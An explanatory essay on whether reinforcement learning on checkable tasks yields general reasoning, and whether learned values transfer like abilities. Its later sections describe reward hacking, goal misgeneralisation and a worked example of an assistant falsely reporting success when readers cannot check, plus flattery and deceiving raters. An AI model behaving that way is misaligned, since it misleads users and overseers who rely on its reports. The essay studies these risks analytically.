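# Whether training on correct answers to varied tasks produces general reasoning, and whether values transfer the same way

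## What is being claimed and how transfer is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn first by predicting text and then by practising on tasks. Much of that practice now consists of problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and computer code. Developers reward correct answers and expect the model to develop a general ability to reason, including about subjects the practice never covered. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), calls this the big research bet of the AI companies. The bet is that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks across thousands of varied environments will acquire general problem-solving skills, such as making progress on an open-ended job for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of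 a software project, in which the model acts and a program scores the outcome. Patel has doubts about the bet, but developers describe it in much the same terms.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said in Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that training environments are not meant to teach a model every skill one by one. He expects practice on tasks to generalise as it widens from mathematics contests to code and beyond, in the same way that training on text did. In his account, GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of literary writing, and getting better at predicting that did little for its predictions of other text. Generalisation appeared only with GPT-2, which learned from a broad sweep of the internet. Given a list of house sizes and prices, GPT-2 could continue the pattern, a crude linear regression on data it had never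 seen. Amodei also says that gains on checkable tasks already carry over to uncheckable ones, though he is a little uncertain about work such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. His evidence is an analogy and an insider's impression, and he gives no measurements.

The bet combines three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that training helps with new tasks of the same kind, so a model that has practiced a thousand algebra problems does better on the next one. A stronger claim is that training also helps with other kinds of task, so practicing algebra improves how the model reads contracts. The strongest is that enough training will let a model do anything a capable person could learn, including tasks nobody can build a simulator for. Patel's examples of such tasks are winning an election and building a space-launch business.

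*Transfer* is a change that training causes in performance on tasks outside the training set. Near transfer is to tasks that resemble the training tasks, and far transfer is to tasks that share little with them on the surface. The bolder claims hold only if what transfers is *general reasoning*, meaning methods of solving problems that work across domains, as distinct from knowledge of any one domain. For example, training on algebra could lead a model to check each step when it works on contract law, without giving it any information about how judges read ambiguous clauses.

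The same question arises for *learned values*, the dispositions that determine what a trained system aims at or refuses to do. Developers train honesty and restraint in some situations and hope to see them in others. For example, *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) trained a model to admit ignorance. On a question with a known answer, a correct reply scored 1, a wrong reply 0, and "I don't know" 0.25. On a question that the model ought to decline, "I don't know" scored 1 and any attempt scored 0. The model might become honest about the limits of its knowledge in general, including when it reports on its own work. Or it might learn a rule for quiz questions, which is to guess on a clearly answerable question if the chance of being right exceeds one in four.

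### How a language model is trained

Pre-training comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. The largest K2-Horizon model processed 15.1 trillion tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, describes the resulting *base model* as having "knowledge without behavior", meaning that it knows a great deal but does little with that knowledge when instructed.

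Many developers then add mid-training, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as any phase between pre-training and post-training, usually with more specialised data such as code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens in this phase, including records of models operating software step by step.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the main methods of post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate written example answers. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* rewards outputs that people prefer. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the method behind the claim about general reasoning, uses an automatic check instead of human preferences and rewards the model when the check finds its answer to a task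 correct.

The order of training stages varies. The K2 Team ran reinforcement learning first and supervised fine-tuning afterwards. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), trained one model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning straight from the base model, with no example answers. Its successor, R1, went through a longer sequence of stages, with separate rewards for reasoning and values. Fixed rules scored mathematics, code and logic. One reward model, trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, scored helpfulness, and another, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, scored safety. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. If reasoning spreads further than values in such a model, the cause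 could be the difference in training rather than the nature of values.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Suppose a model is asked for the sum of the multiples of 7 between 1 and 100. There are fourteen of them, and they add up to 735. The model writes, say, eight separate solutions, which differ because there is a little randomness in its choice of words. Two of them arrive at 735, while one of the others counts fifteen multiples and gets 840. A program compares each final answer with the stored one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

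The training procedure then scores each attempt against its group. Both DeepSeek and the K2 Team use this formula:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. The update changes the model's internal numbers to make the words of the two passing attempts somewhat more probable and those of the six failures somewhat less. The process then repeats with the next problem. This is *on-policy training* because the model learns from outputs it has just produced, unlike supervised fine-tuning, which uses answers somebody else wrote.

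The check covers only the final answer. If one of the passing attempts reached 735 through two errors that cancelled out, the update reinforces those errors too. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing, so the K2 Team discards such groups. *What Broke & Why* notes that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". The check itself can also be wrong. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) found at least one quality issue in more than 60% of the training environments in one collection.

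DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using this loop with sound checks. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts per question. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is strong evidence for the modest claim, since the training included mathematics. DeepSeek's own assessment is less encouraging for the bolder claims. It found that R1-Zero's performance was limited in writing and open-domain question answering, which it attributed to the narrow focus on reasoning tasks.

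### The transfer ratio

A before-and-after comparison is a poor measure of transfer, because a score can move for reasons that have nothing to do with the subject of the training. The remedy is a control model, a copy of the same starting model that goes through comparable further training without the ingredient under study. Transfer is then a ratio:

transfer = gain on the untrained domain over the control ÷ gain on the trained domain

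In a hypothetical example, training on mathematics raises a model's mathematics score from 40 to 60, while the control stays at 40. On a law test that neither model trained for, the mathematics model scores 54 and the control scores 51. Transfer is the 3-point difference in law divided by the 20-point gain in mathematics, or 0.15. If both models had started at 49 in law, a comparison without the control would have given 5/20, or 0.25, because it would have included two points that the control also gained. A ratio of 0 means no transfer, and a negative ratio means the training hurt performance on the untrained task.

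How much transfer a study finds depends a good deal on its control. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, scored by a verifier, with reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, scored by a model of human preference. The chat training raised mathematics and code scores nearly as much as the mathematics training did, so mathematics training would show very little benefit for code if the control were a chat-trained model. This could mean that chat training transfers well to mathematics, or that almost any reinforcement learning brings out skills the base model already had. The experiments used small models (mostly 4 to 8 billion parameters) that answered in a single turn without extended reasoning, so larger systems may behave differently.

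The ratio can mislead when its denominator is small. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a related measure, the Transferability Index, which divides the average percentage gain over the base model in other domains by the average percentage gain in mathematics. One fine-tuned model in the paper improved only slightly in mathematics, from an average of 27.7 to 32.3, and had an index of +741.5 for other kinds of reasoning and −250.2 for tasks that need little reasoning. The paper's model trained by reinforcement learning improved far more in mathematics and had indices of +79.6 and +29.3. This doesn't show that the first model transferred its reasoning nine times as well, because nearly all of its +741.5 comes from one planning test, ACPBench, where the base model scored 10.7 and the tuned model 69.3. On the other three reasoning tests,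 the tuned model's scores fell by an average of about 4%. Reports of such a ratio should therefore include the raw scores.

Transfer of values is calculated the same way, using the rate of some behaviour instead of a test score. *LegoEnv* (2026) reports a small example of negative transfer. After supervised training on software tasks, two models became five to eight points worse at declining requests that their tools could not serve. The paper attributes this to the training tasks, which all called for an action and so never rewarded declining.

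### What else can raise a score

An *unseen domain* is a subject or kind of task absent from the training stage under study, though it may have appeared in earlier stages. Pre-training covers so much text that hardly any subject is new to the model as a whole. For K2-Horizon, the K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist copies of a model, one each for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, then merged them. The pass rate on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, rose from 37.8% to 46.1%. The team counts this as general transfer because no specialist had trained on such tasks. But mid-training had included terminal data, and the office-work specialist had practised typing commands in a sandbox, so the gain is near transfer at best, and it was measured without a control. Later supervised fine-tuning, which included examples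 from the test's own command-line interface, raised the pass rate to 70.2%.

Higher scores may also reflect better answer formatting rather than better reasoning. A model that knows the answer but writes it in a form the checker cannot read gets no credit, and training on any subject may fix that. This seems to explain the ACPBench gain, since the score rose from 10.7 to between 65 and 69 under every training method Huan and colleagues tried. In K2-Horizon's office-work training, about half of the apparent gain in reward came from avoiding penalties, chiefly for malformed commands, rather than from solving more tasks. But formatting cannot explain the rise to 46.1% on Terminal-Bench, because the merged model passed more often than before even though it had more responses rejected for bad format (3.26 per attempt, up from 1.49).

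Length is harder to classify. During training, R1-Zero's solutions grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and the model checked its work more and explored more alternatives. K2-Horizon's tool-use specialist went from 10,700 tokens per task to 18,300. A model that has learned to work longer will probably do so on law questions too. Whether that counts as better reasoning depends on what one wants to know, but a fair comparison would allow the control model the same number of tokens.

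*Elicitation* means making a model more reliable at something it could already do. The K2 Team looked for it by giving the office-work specialist 32 attempts at each task. The chance of success on a single attempt rose from 73.3% to 89.3%. The chance that at least one of the 32 succeeded rose by less, from 90.7% to 98.1%, so most of the improvement came on tasks the model could already solve sometimes, though it also solved some that it had previously failed on every attempt. Whether an improvement comes from elicitation or a new ability may not matter to a customer, but it matters for the bet, because the boldest claim requires abilities that no earlier stage of training supplied.

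### How far is far

"Near" and "far" are imprecise terms. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) offers a scale for them. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a familiar task, as when a program trained to tell cats from dogs classifies new photographs. Broad generalisation covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations the designers did not foresee. Chollet's example is a household robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 he knew of no example outside biology. The three claims in the bet roughly match these levels, though the step from algebra to contract law falls somewhere between broad and extreme.

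Most current tests of transfer in *agents*, models that act through software tools, measure relatively local transfer. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that, after training in synthetic tool-use environments, a model scored 7.8 and 9.8 points higher than its earlier version on two outside tests of tool use. *CrossEnv* (2026) tests transfer at three increasing distances: familiar environments in new combinations, jobs of up to 28 tool calls after training on at most 14, and outside tasks that resemble the training less. Its two larger models improved on the longer jobs, while the smallest got worse at them late in training. In a reinforcement-learning run described in *LegoEnv*, the pass rate on outside tasks started at 37.6% and levelled off at 38 to 41%, a gain that was not statistically significant. The training reward kept rising after that.

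Chollet argues that with unlimited training data, developers can bring a system to any level of skill at a task, which hides how little the system generalises. A company that builds an environment for every skill its customers want can report high scores on all of them, even if its model generalises only from one spreadsheet to another. Chollet therefore separates situations that are new to the system from those that are also new to its developers. To measure broad abilities, he asks for tasks that the developers did not know about in advance.

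## Arguments that correct answers select for general reasoning

One argument for expecting general reasoning comes from a critic of the companies making the bet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave it in 2022 in points 21 and 22 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to think that advanced AI will kill everyone. He wanted to show that abilities will spread further than good values, since he thinks that reasoning has a common core and values have none. The half about abilities can stand alone. It has four premises:

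1. The world has one set of facts. Questions about what it is like, and about how to find out, therefore have roughly one set of right answers whatever the task.
2. A system with false beliefs, or with a bad way of forming beliefs, makes wrong predictions, and training corrects it.
3. A relatively simple core of methods explains success on most complicated tasks.
4. Training that pushes hard enough for performance finds this core instead of a separate trick for each task.

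The conclusion is that a system trained hard enough on correct answers learns methods that also work on tasks it wasn't trained on. Yudkowsky's main example is humans, who reached the Moon with brains that evolved for other things.

He also gives an everyday example. Nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones, because any method that works for red cars works for blue ones too. The example is convincing, but the two tasks are almost the same, since colour makes no difference to driving. Transfer from algebra to contract law depends much more on whether the two share the same underlying reasoning.

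Training pushes a model to correct a wrong belief only when that belief changes a scored answer. A model that misunderstands how judges read ambiguous clauses can still get full reward on an algebra problem. Pre-training tests a wide range of beliefs, because the model has to predict text about nearly everything and every bad guess counts against it. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code tests far fewer, so practice in one subject should do little for a model's knowledge of another. Methods are more likely to transfer, because a bad habit such as relying on unchecked steps lowers reward in every subject where the model has it.

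Yudkowsky asserts that training will find the shared core more than he argues for it. His claim that abilities generalize further than values applies "once capabilities start to generalize far", which leaves open how much training that takes.

### Why one method could beat many tricks

A common way to defend the missing step uses *description length*, the number of bits in the shortest program that carries out a method. (For a piece of data, the length of the shortest program that produces it is its *Kolmogorov complexity*.) Here is an illustration with made-up figures. Training covers k families of tasks, such as algebra, scheduling and sorting. A separate trick for each family takes 600 bits. One general method takes 10,000 bits, plus 100 bits to adapt it to each family:

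separate tricks = 600 × k

general method = 10,000 + 100 × k

| Families of tasks | Separate tricks (bits) | General method (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,000 | 11,000 |
| 20 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 50 | 30,000 | 15,000 |

The general method and the collection of tricks are equally long at 20 task families, and beyond that the general method is shorter. If training favours short solutions, a model that practises on 10 families will learn tricks, while one that practises on 50 will learn to reason. The second model then needs only 100 more bits to learn a new family, instead of 600. Because it still has to learn those 100 bits, the example predicts faster learning on new families, but not success without practice.

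The example assumes that the families share structure. The crossover point is the general method's fixed 10,000 bits divided by the 500 bits it saves per family. If the families have less in common and adapting the general method takes 550 bits each time, it saves only 50 bits per family, and the crossover rises from 20 families to 200. If adapting takes 600 bits or more, the general method never uses fewer bits than separate methods.

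The example also assumes that training finds short solutions. Reinforcement learning does not measure the length of a program, and a long solution close to what the model already does may be easier to reach than a short one far away. If the base model has already learned the general method from text during pre-training, reinforcement learning does not need to supply the 10,000 bits, and the general method has the advantage from the first family on. But reinforcement learning would then be eliciting an existing ability rather than creating one.

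### No free lunch, and the reply to it

Neither assumption follows from logic alone. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert began publishing in the 1990s, show that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning algorithms do equally well on cases outside their training data (Wolpert, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, 2020).

Suppose a learner has seen the digits 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and has to predict the next one. Both 1 and 0 are consistent with what it has seen. If they are equally likely, the rule "continue the pattern" is right half the time, and so is "break the pattern". A perfect record on the first five digits therefore doesn't help the learner choose between them.

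Wolpert draws out how strange the consequences are. Scientists often compare learning methods by testing them on data held back from training, and they keep the method that does best. Someone who always kept the worst would do just as well, averaged over all possible problems. What rescues ordinary practice is that the world doesn't pose all problems equally often. In simplified form, Wolpert's formula is:

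expected performance = sum over all problems of (probability that the world poses the problem × the algorithm's performance on it)

An algorithm does well if it is good at the problems it is likely to face. Any argument that training on correct answers produces general reasoning therefore needs a claim about what the world is like. Yudkowsky makes such a claim when he ties his core of reasoning to "low-entropy high-structure environments", meaning environments with a lot of regularity.

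Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, offer evidence that the real world fits this description. Nearly all the problems in Wolpert's average are noise, and fewer than one in 500,000 random bit strings have a description at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. But when the team used trained networks to compress the labels in ordinary tables and image collections, the result for most of the tables was much shorter than a plain listing, even counting the size of the network and the decoding program.

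They also found that language models favor simple sequences. They gave GPT-3 number sequences generated by arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from (2 + i) × i. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its formula got longer, and larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences more probability than smaller ones did. Even untrained copies of GPT-2, with random internal numbers, produced simple, repetitive sequences more often than chance would.

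A preference for short solutions has a measurable benefit. Goldblum and colleagues use a standard result about a method with a description length of K bits that has had n training examples. With probability 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples exceeds its error rate on the training examples by at most:

√((K × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n)

In the illustration above, the separate tricks for 50 families took 30,000 bits and the general method took 15,000. With a million training examples and 99% confidence, the tricks could do up to 10.2 percentage points worse on new examples than in training, and the general method up to 7.2. This favors the general method, but the formula assumes that the new examples come from the same source as the training examples.

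Wolpert had already answered earlier arguments from simplicity. They assume a particular *prior*, a view of which problems are likely before any data come in, and he points out that his theorems are consistent with such an assumption. He is right about the mathematics, but Goldblum and colleagues add evidence that the assumption suits many kinds of real data, so the theorems do not prove that AI must stay narrow.

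This is much less than the bet needs. In one experiment the team turned tables of data on topics such as airline delays and web page clicks into images, and fed them to a small network of a type designed for photographs. The network did well, but it learned each table from that table's own examples. So one kind of learner can learn many subjects if it has examples of each. Transfer would require training on airline delays to improve the network's predictions of clicks.

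### Baxter's model of learning from many tasks

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) describes how practice on some tasks helps with others. The learner sees several examples of each of several training tasks, which are drawn at random from a fixed source. It uses them to choose a set of candidate solutions that should contain a good one for every task from that source. In handwriting recognition, for instance, each task might be to tell one character from all the others. The learner could discover that ignoring small rotations helps with every character. For a new character, it would then consider only solutions that ignore small rotations, so it would need fewer examples.

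Baxter proves that if n and m are large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

average error on new tasks from Q ≤ average error on the training tasks + ε

Error here means the error of the best solution in H for each task. The number of training tasks is large enough if:

n ≥ (256 ÷ ε²) × ln(8C ÷ δ)

C measures capacity, roughly the number of substantially different sets H that the learner has to choose from. A similar condition applies to m, the number of examples per task, and in favourable cases the required m falls as the number of tasks rises.

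For neural networks that learn features shared across tasks, Baxter shows that the number of examples needed per task is proportional to a + b/n, where n is the number of tasks. Here a is the number a learner would need if it knew the right features from the start, and b reflects how many possible features it must search. If a is 50 and b is 10,000, then, ignoring constant factors, a learner with one task needs 10,050 examples. With a hundred tasks it needs 150 examples of each, and with a thousand it needs 60. As in the description-length example, the work of discovering what the tasks have in common is divided among them.

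This theorem supports varied training, and Baxter cites an experiment that fits it. He and Peter Bartlett trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters, and it then worked unchanged for learning 2,600 others. But the theorem's bound on n is very loose. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, it comes to about 130,000 tasks even if C is 1, when the learner has essentially nothing to choose between. That many tasks is certain to be enough, but a learner may need far fewer.

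The guarantee also applies only to the average error across new tasks. If that average is 5%, as many as one task in ten could have an error of 50%. The learner still needs some examples of each new task, because H only narrows its search.

The main limitation for the bet is that the new tasks must come from Q. If Q is the collection of environments that AI companies build, the theorem covers further environments of the same sort, but it doesn't cover contract law unless someone builds environments for it. One could instead define Q as all the work that people do, but then the training tasks would have to be a random sample of that work. They aren't, because developers pick tasks that a program can check, and adding more of those tasks doesn't make the sample more representative.

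### What success at long tasks requires

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, presents a theorem about what an agent must have learned if it already succeeds at many tasks. The paper defines a world model as an approximation of the probabilities that each action leads from one state of the environment to another.

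They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its probabilities never change, and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent always sees which state it is in and chooses its actions without randomness. It can receive any goal made up of at most n sub-goals in sequence, including either-or goals. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

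Under these assumptions, Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can reconstruct the environment's probabilities just by giving the agent goals and watching what it chooses. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, the reconstructed value is wrong by at most:

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

When P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 if the agent can handle 101 sub-goals, and at most 0.024 if it can handle 1,001.

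In the proof, an observer has the agent choose between bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a certain door 70% of the time. The observer lets the robot choose between two goals for its next 100 pushes, opening the door at most k times or opening it more than k times. Each option requires a different first move, so the first move reveals the choice. When k is small, a good agent chooses "more than k". It switches to "at most k" when k is around 70, so the observer can infer the probability from the switching point. An agent that had not learned the odds would switch in the wrong place and fail too often.

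This supports the bet in one respect, because the proof requires good performance on only n well-chosen goals, and the knowledge behind that performance is enough, in principle, to plan for any other goal in the same environment. The assumptions can also be relaxed somewhat. In a small test environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the reconstruction still worked well on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half.

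The theorem counts an agent as "general" if it can pursue many goals in one environment with fixed rules. An agent that has mastered a warehouse could meet this standard and know nothing about hospitals. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate the software environments agents work in, reads more into the theorem, taking it to establish that general-purpose agents need world models.

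Richens and colleagues themselves point out that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one, because adapting requires knowing what causes what. In a power station where the pressure and the gauge reading always move together, an agent could meet every goal without knowing which drives the other, but it would need to know this if the gauge broke.

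The theorem also doesn't show that rewarding correct answers will produce a capable agent. Richens and colleagues conclude that in domains too open or unpredictable to model, nothing guarantees success on long tasks, and an agent will have to do some of its learning as it goes. Patel's example of winning an election probably falls in such a domain.

### Shortcuts that pass every check

A method can give the right answer to every training problem and be useless elsewhere. If the answer to every mathematics problem in training is a small whole number, a model might learn to try small whole numbers until one fits. Its answers would always pass the checker, and more problems of the same kind would strengthen the habit. This is the most serious objection to the argument, because even if the shared facts and the common core exist, training may not find them.

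Yudkowsky's own reasoning supports this. He says reality doesn't "hit back" against goals that fit the training cases but go wrong on a wider range. The same is true of methods, as long as training doesn't include that wider range.

A preference for short solutions does not solve the problem either, since a shortcut may be the shortest solution. In the description-length example, a third method might take 4,000 bits plus 100 per family but work only on problems with a single short answer. If every family in training has such answers, this method is 6,000 bits shorter than the general one, whether there are 50 families or 5,000.

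Families on which the shortcut fails could reverse the order. The model would need a separate trick for each one, at 600 bits instead of 100. Twelve such families would cancel the shortcut's advantage, and a thirteenth would make the general method the shortest. So the number of families on which the shortcut fails matters more than the total number. Experiments with small learning systems can measure how much variety it takes to reverse the order in practice.

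Some evidence suggests that networks do learn shortcuts. Goldblum and colleagues, whose paper is mostly about how broadly networks learn, note that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input. This keeps them from running many simple procedures that would generalise well. The paper cites work from 2022 in which transformers given problems with a repeating, nested structure learned shortcuts that generalised poorly. This evidence may have little bearing on current reasoning models, which can spread a computation over thousands of written steps. But it does show that a network may not easily learn a short, general method even when one exists.

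Shortcuts probably work less well on longer tasks. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent with only one-step goals can choose perfectly without a world model, so only longer goals force it to learn how its environment works. If that carries over to language models, training on software projects that take weeks should select for understanding more strongly than training on quiz questions, though the understanding would still be of software projects.

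The argument can survive the objection if three conditions hold. Training must include enough tasks on which each shortcut fails, including shortcuts the developers haven't thought of. Checks must catch those failures. The model must also be able to carry out the general method and already use it in some of its attempts, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model tries.

Finally, the methods that work on the training tasks must also work in the distant domain. If skill in contract law is mostly knowing how courts have read similar clauses, a habit of checking each step will help a model only a limited amount.

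## Arguments about whether values transfer as reasoning does

A system can know what people value without caring about it. A fraudster, for example, has to understand his victims' hopes and fears to exploit them. A language model learns what people value during pre-training, as it learns other abilities. People write constantly about what they want, admire and resent, so a model that misjudges them predicts their words badly, and training corrects it. The model's learned values determine what it does with this knowledge.

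People who say that abilities "generalise further" than values are predicting *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the intended one. For example, an agent trained on the video game CoinRun ran skilfully past the coin it was supposed to collect. Similarly, a model trained to report honestly on its software work might understand the statistics in a medical trial but write a misleading summary because the trial's sponsor would like the result. If the summary was misleading because the model didn't understand the statistics, that would be a failure of ability instead.

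### Why training may not correct a goal

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect such failures. The first is that wrong predictions expose a false belief, but nothing comparable exposes a bad goal. An agent that wants to help its users and an agent that wants to please them can both have accurate beliefs and sensible plans, and neither will find a contradiction in its aims by thinking harder. The second is that values lack the common core he sees in reasoning, so there is nothing as easy for training to find. His main example is that natural selection for inclusive genetic fitness produced people who use contraception.

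Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, makes the same case at greater length in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). *Alignment* means that a system has the values its developers intended. Soares expects that some system will eventually master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training for its most skilled feats, and that its alignment will prove shallow at the same time.

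Training corrects values as well as reasoning in the cases that somebody checks. Developers reward models for helpful and harmless answers, so a goal that produces dangerous ones reduces the model's reward, just as a wrong sum does. Values and reasoning differ in the cases that nobody checks. A model that is wrong about how concrete sets will run into trouble on a building site without any effort from its developers, but a model that is honest only with people who can catch it lying will run into no trouble with people who can't.

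Checks on values are also easier to fool. Yudkowsky points out that a model can earn a person's reward by deceiving them, so the reward is not a reliable sign of good behaviour. Checks on mathematics have flaws too, but a developer can usually compare the model's answer with one worked out independently. To check honesty, the developer may have only the judgement of the person the model has misled. Developers also cannot let a model do something catastrophic in order to penalise it afterwards, so restraint learned in safe situations has to transfer to dangerous ones.

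### A faulty skill and a faulty goal

Other alignment researchers add that many more kinds of training produce ability than produce good values. Greater ability raises scores on almost any task, so developers can make mistakes and still produce a more capable model. A model accidentally trained on the Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records still learns something useful. Even a model that cheats on its tests gets practice at solving problems, because it has to work out how to cheat. Mistakes are more damaging in training for values. If raters prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, training rewards flattery over sincerity.

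The same researchers argue that capable systems repair their own skills but not their own goals. In their first example, nearly every logarithm problem in a model's training happens to have an answer beginning with 2. The model learns to calculate logarithms, but it also learns to guess that the answer starts with 2. When it later models a suspension bridge in a storm, the results make no sense. Because its goal is a design that works, the model looks for the error, traces it to the logarithm and recalculates it without relying on its first guess.

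Suppose that training meant to teach kindness gave slightly higher scores for flattery, and the model came to want both to be nice and to make people psychologically dependent on it. The model may well notice the second desire. But none of its plans fail because of that desire, so it has no equivalent of the bridge that didn't behave as expected. Whether it suppresses the desire, keeps it or gives up on niceness depends on its other desires, which came from the same flawed training.

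A model can correct its skills only where its errors show. A bridge simulation exposes a miscalculated logarithm within minutes, but a misread contract clause may cause no trouble until a court rules on it years later, if ever. In subjects like law, a model's mistakes could last as long as its faulty goals.

A model could have a reason to repair its goals if it wanted to have the values its developers intended. It would then treat its taste for dependence as a fault and perhaps report it. Defenders of the argument reply that developers would first have to instil this wish strongly enough to outweigh the model's other desires. That is true, but getting one wish right may be much easier than getting every value right separately. However, if the wish were slightly wrong, such as a wish for the developers to feel satisfied, it would misdirect all the later repairs.

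### Two goals with the same training record

Two goals can lead to the same behavior throughout training and different behavior afterward, as an invented example shows. An assistant finishes a software task and reports success or failure. The truth goal is to make a true report. The approval goal is to gain the reader's approval, which is 1 for a reported success that the reader believes, 0.5 for an admitted failure and 0 for a report the reader catches as false.

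| Situation | Report | Truth goal | Approval goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work succeeded, reader can check | Success | 1 | 1 |
| Work succeeded, reader can check | Failure | 0 | 0 |
| Work failed, reader can check | Success | 0 | 0 |
| Work failed, reader can check | Failure | 1 | 0.5 |
| Work failed, reader cannot check | Success | 0 | 1 |
| Work failed, reader cannot check | Failure | 1 | 0.5 |

If the reader can always check during training, a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims for the reader's approval would both report truthfully every time. They would earn identical rewards, so a million more examples of the same kind would not favour either goal. But when the work has failed and the reader cannot check, the model that aims for approval reports success.

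Developers can add this situation to training by breaking a job on purpose, hiding the evidence from the reader, and penalising the model for claiming success. This helps rule out unwanted goals, just as adding task families on which a shortcut fails helps rule out the shortcut. But the new training would still reward a model whose goal is to tell the truth unless nobody, including the developers, could find out. To rule out that goal, the developers would need examples in which they themselves don't know the truth, and they could not score those.

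The table does not show that a model is likely to learn such a goal, because the number of goals that fit a training record is little evidence of which one training will produce. If training favours short solutions, it may favour plain honesty, which is shorter to describe than honesty with a clause about what developers can find out.

### Why simplicity does not identify a goal

A preference for simplicity has limits of its own, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, set out formally. Their subject is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine watches someone's behaviour and works out what goal the person is pursuing. People don't pursue their goals perfectly, so the machine has to infer two things at once:

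behaviour = planner(goal)

The goal assigns a value to each action in each situation, and the planner, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes, turns the goal into behaviour. The machine has data only on the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any goal can explain any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

If a woman carries an umbrella whenever it rains, the natural explanation is that she wants to stay dry and plans sensibly. She might instead want to get wet but plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what would help. Three stranger explanations also fit. She may have no goals and just follow a rule about umbrellas. She may value only the actions she takes, each for its own sake. Or she may dislike exactly the actions she takes and always choose the option she likes least.

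A preference for short explanations doesn't rule out the three strange ones, even when length is measured as description length. Any correct explanation can be run to produce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The strange explanations consist of that description plus a few simple operations, so they are close to the minimum length. The explanation in which she wants to get wet is the natural one with two minus signs added, one on the goal and one on the planner. If the natural explanation takes 5,000 bits, the reversed one might take 5,010.

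Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the natural explanation of a person is longer than the strange ones, because it has to record how large each bias is. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's goals and mistakes would contain many such details, and people from different cultures would disagree about some of them.

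Guessing wrong can have large practical consequences. An earlier result can be used to show that, whatever a helper does, there is some goal on which it falls short by at least half of the greatest shortfall possible.

This theorem shows that a developer who wants a machine to learn human goals from human behaviour must add assumptions about how people plan, and that even a complete record of a model's behaviour would not be enough to determine the model's goals. It bears on transfer less directly than it may appear to, because it assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, which leaves nothing to predict about new ones. It therefore does not show that a trained model will change its behaviour outside training.

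The uncertainty in the table is more ordinary, and Armstrong and Mindermann treat it separately. If an agent plans perfectly, watching it in enough different environments narrows down its goal until only harmless differences of scale remain. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much ambiguity remains under each commonly used model of behaviour. They also give conditions for how far real behaviour can depart from such a model before the inferred goal is wrong. More varied tests therefore help developers, though no test programme will include every environment.

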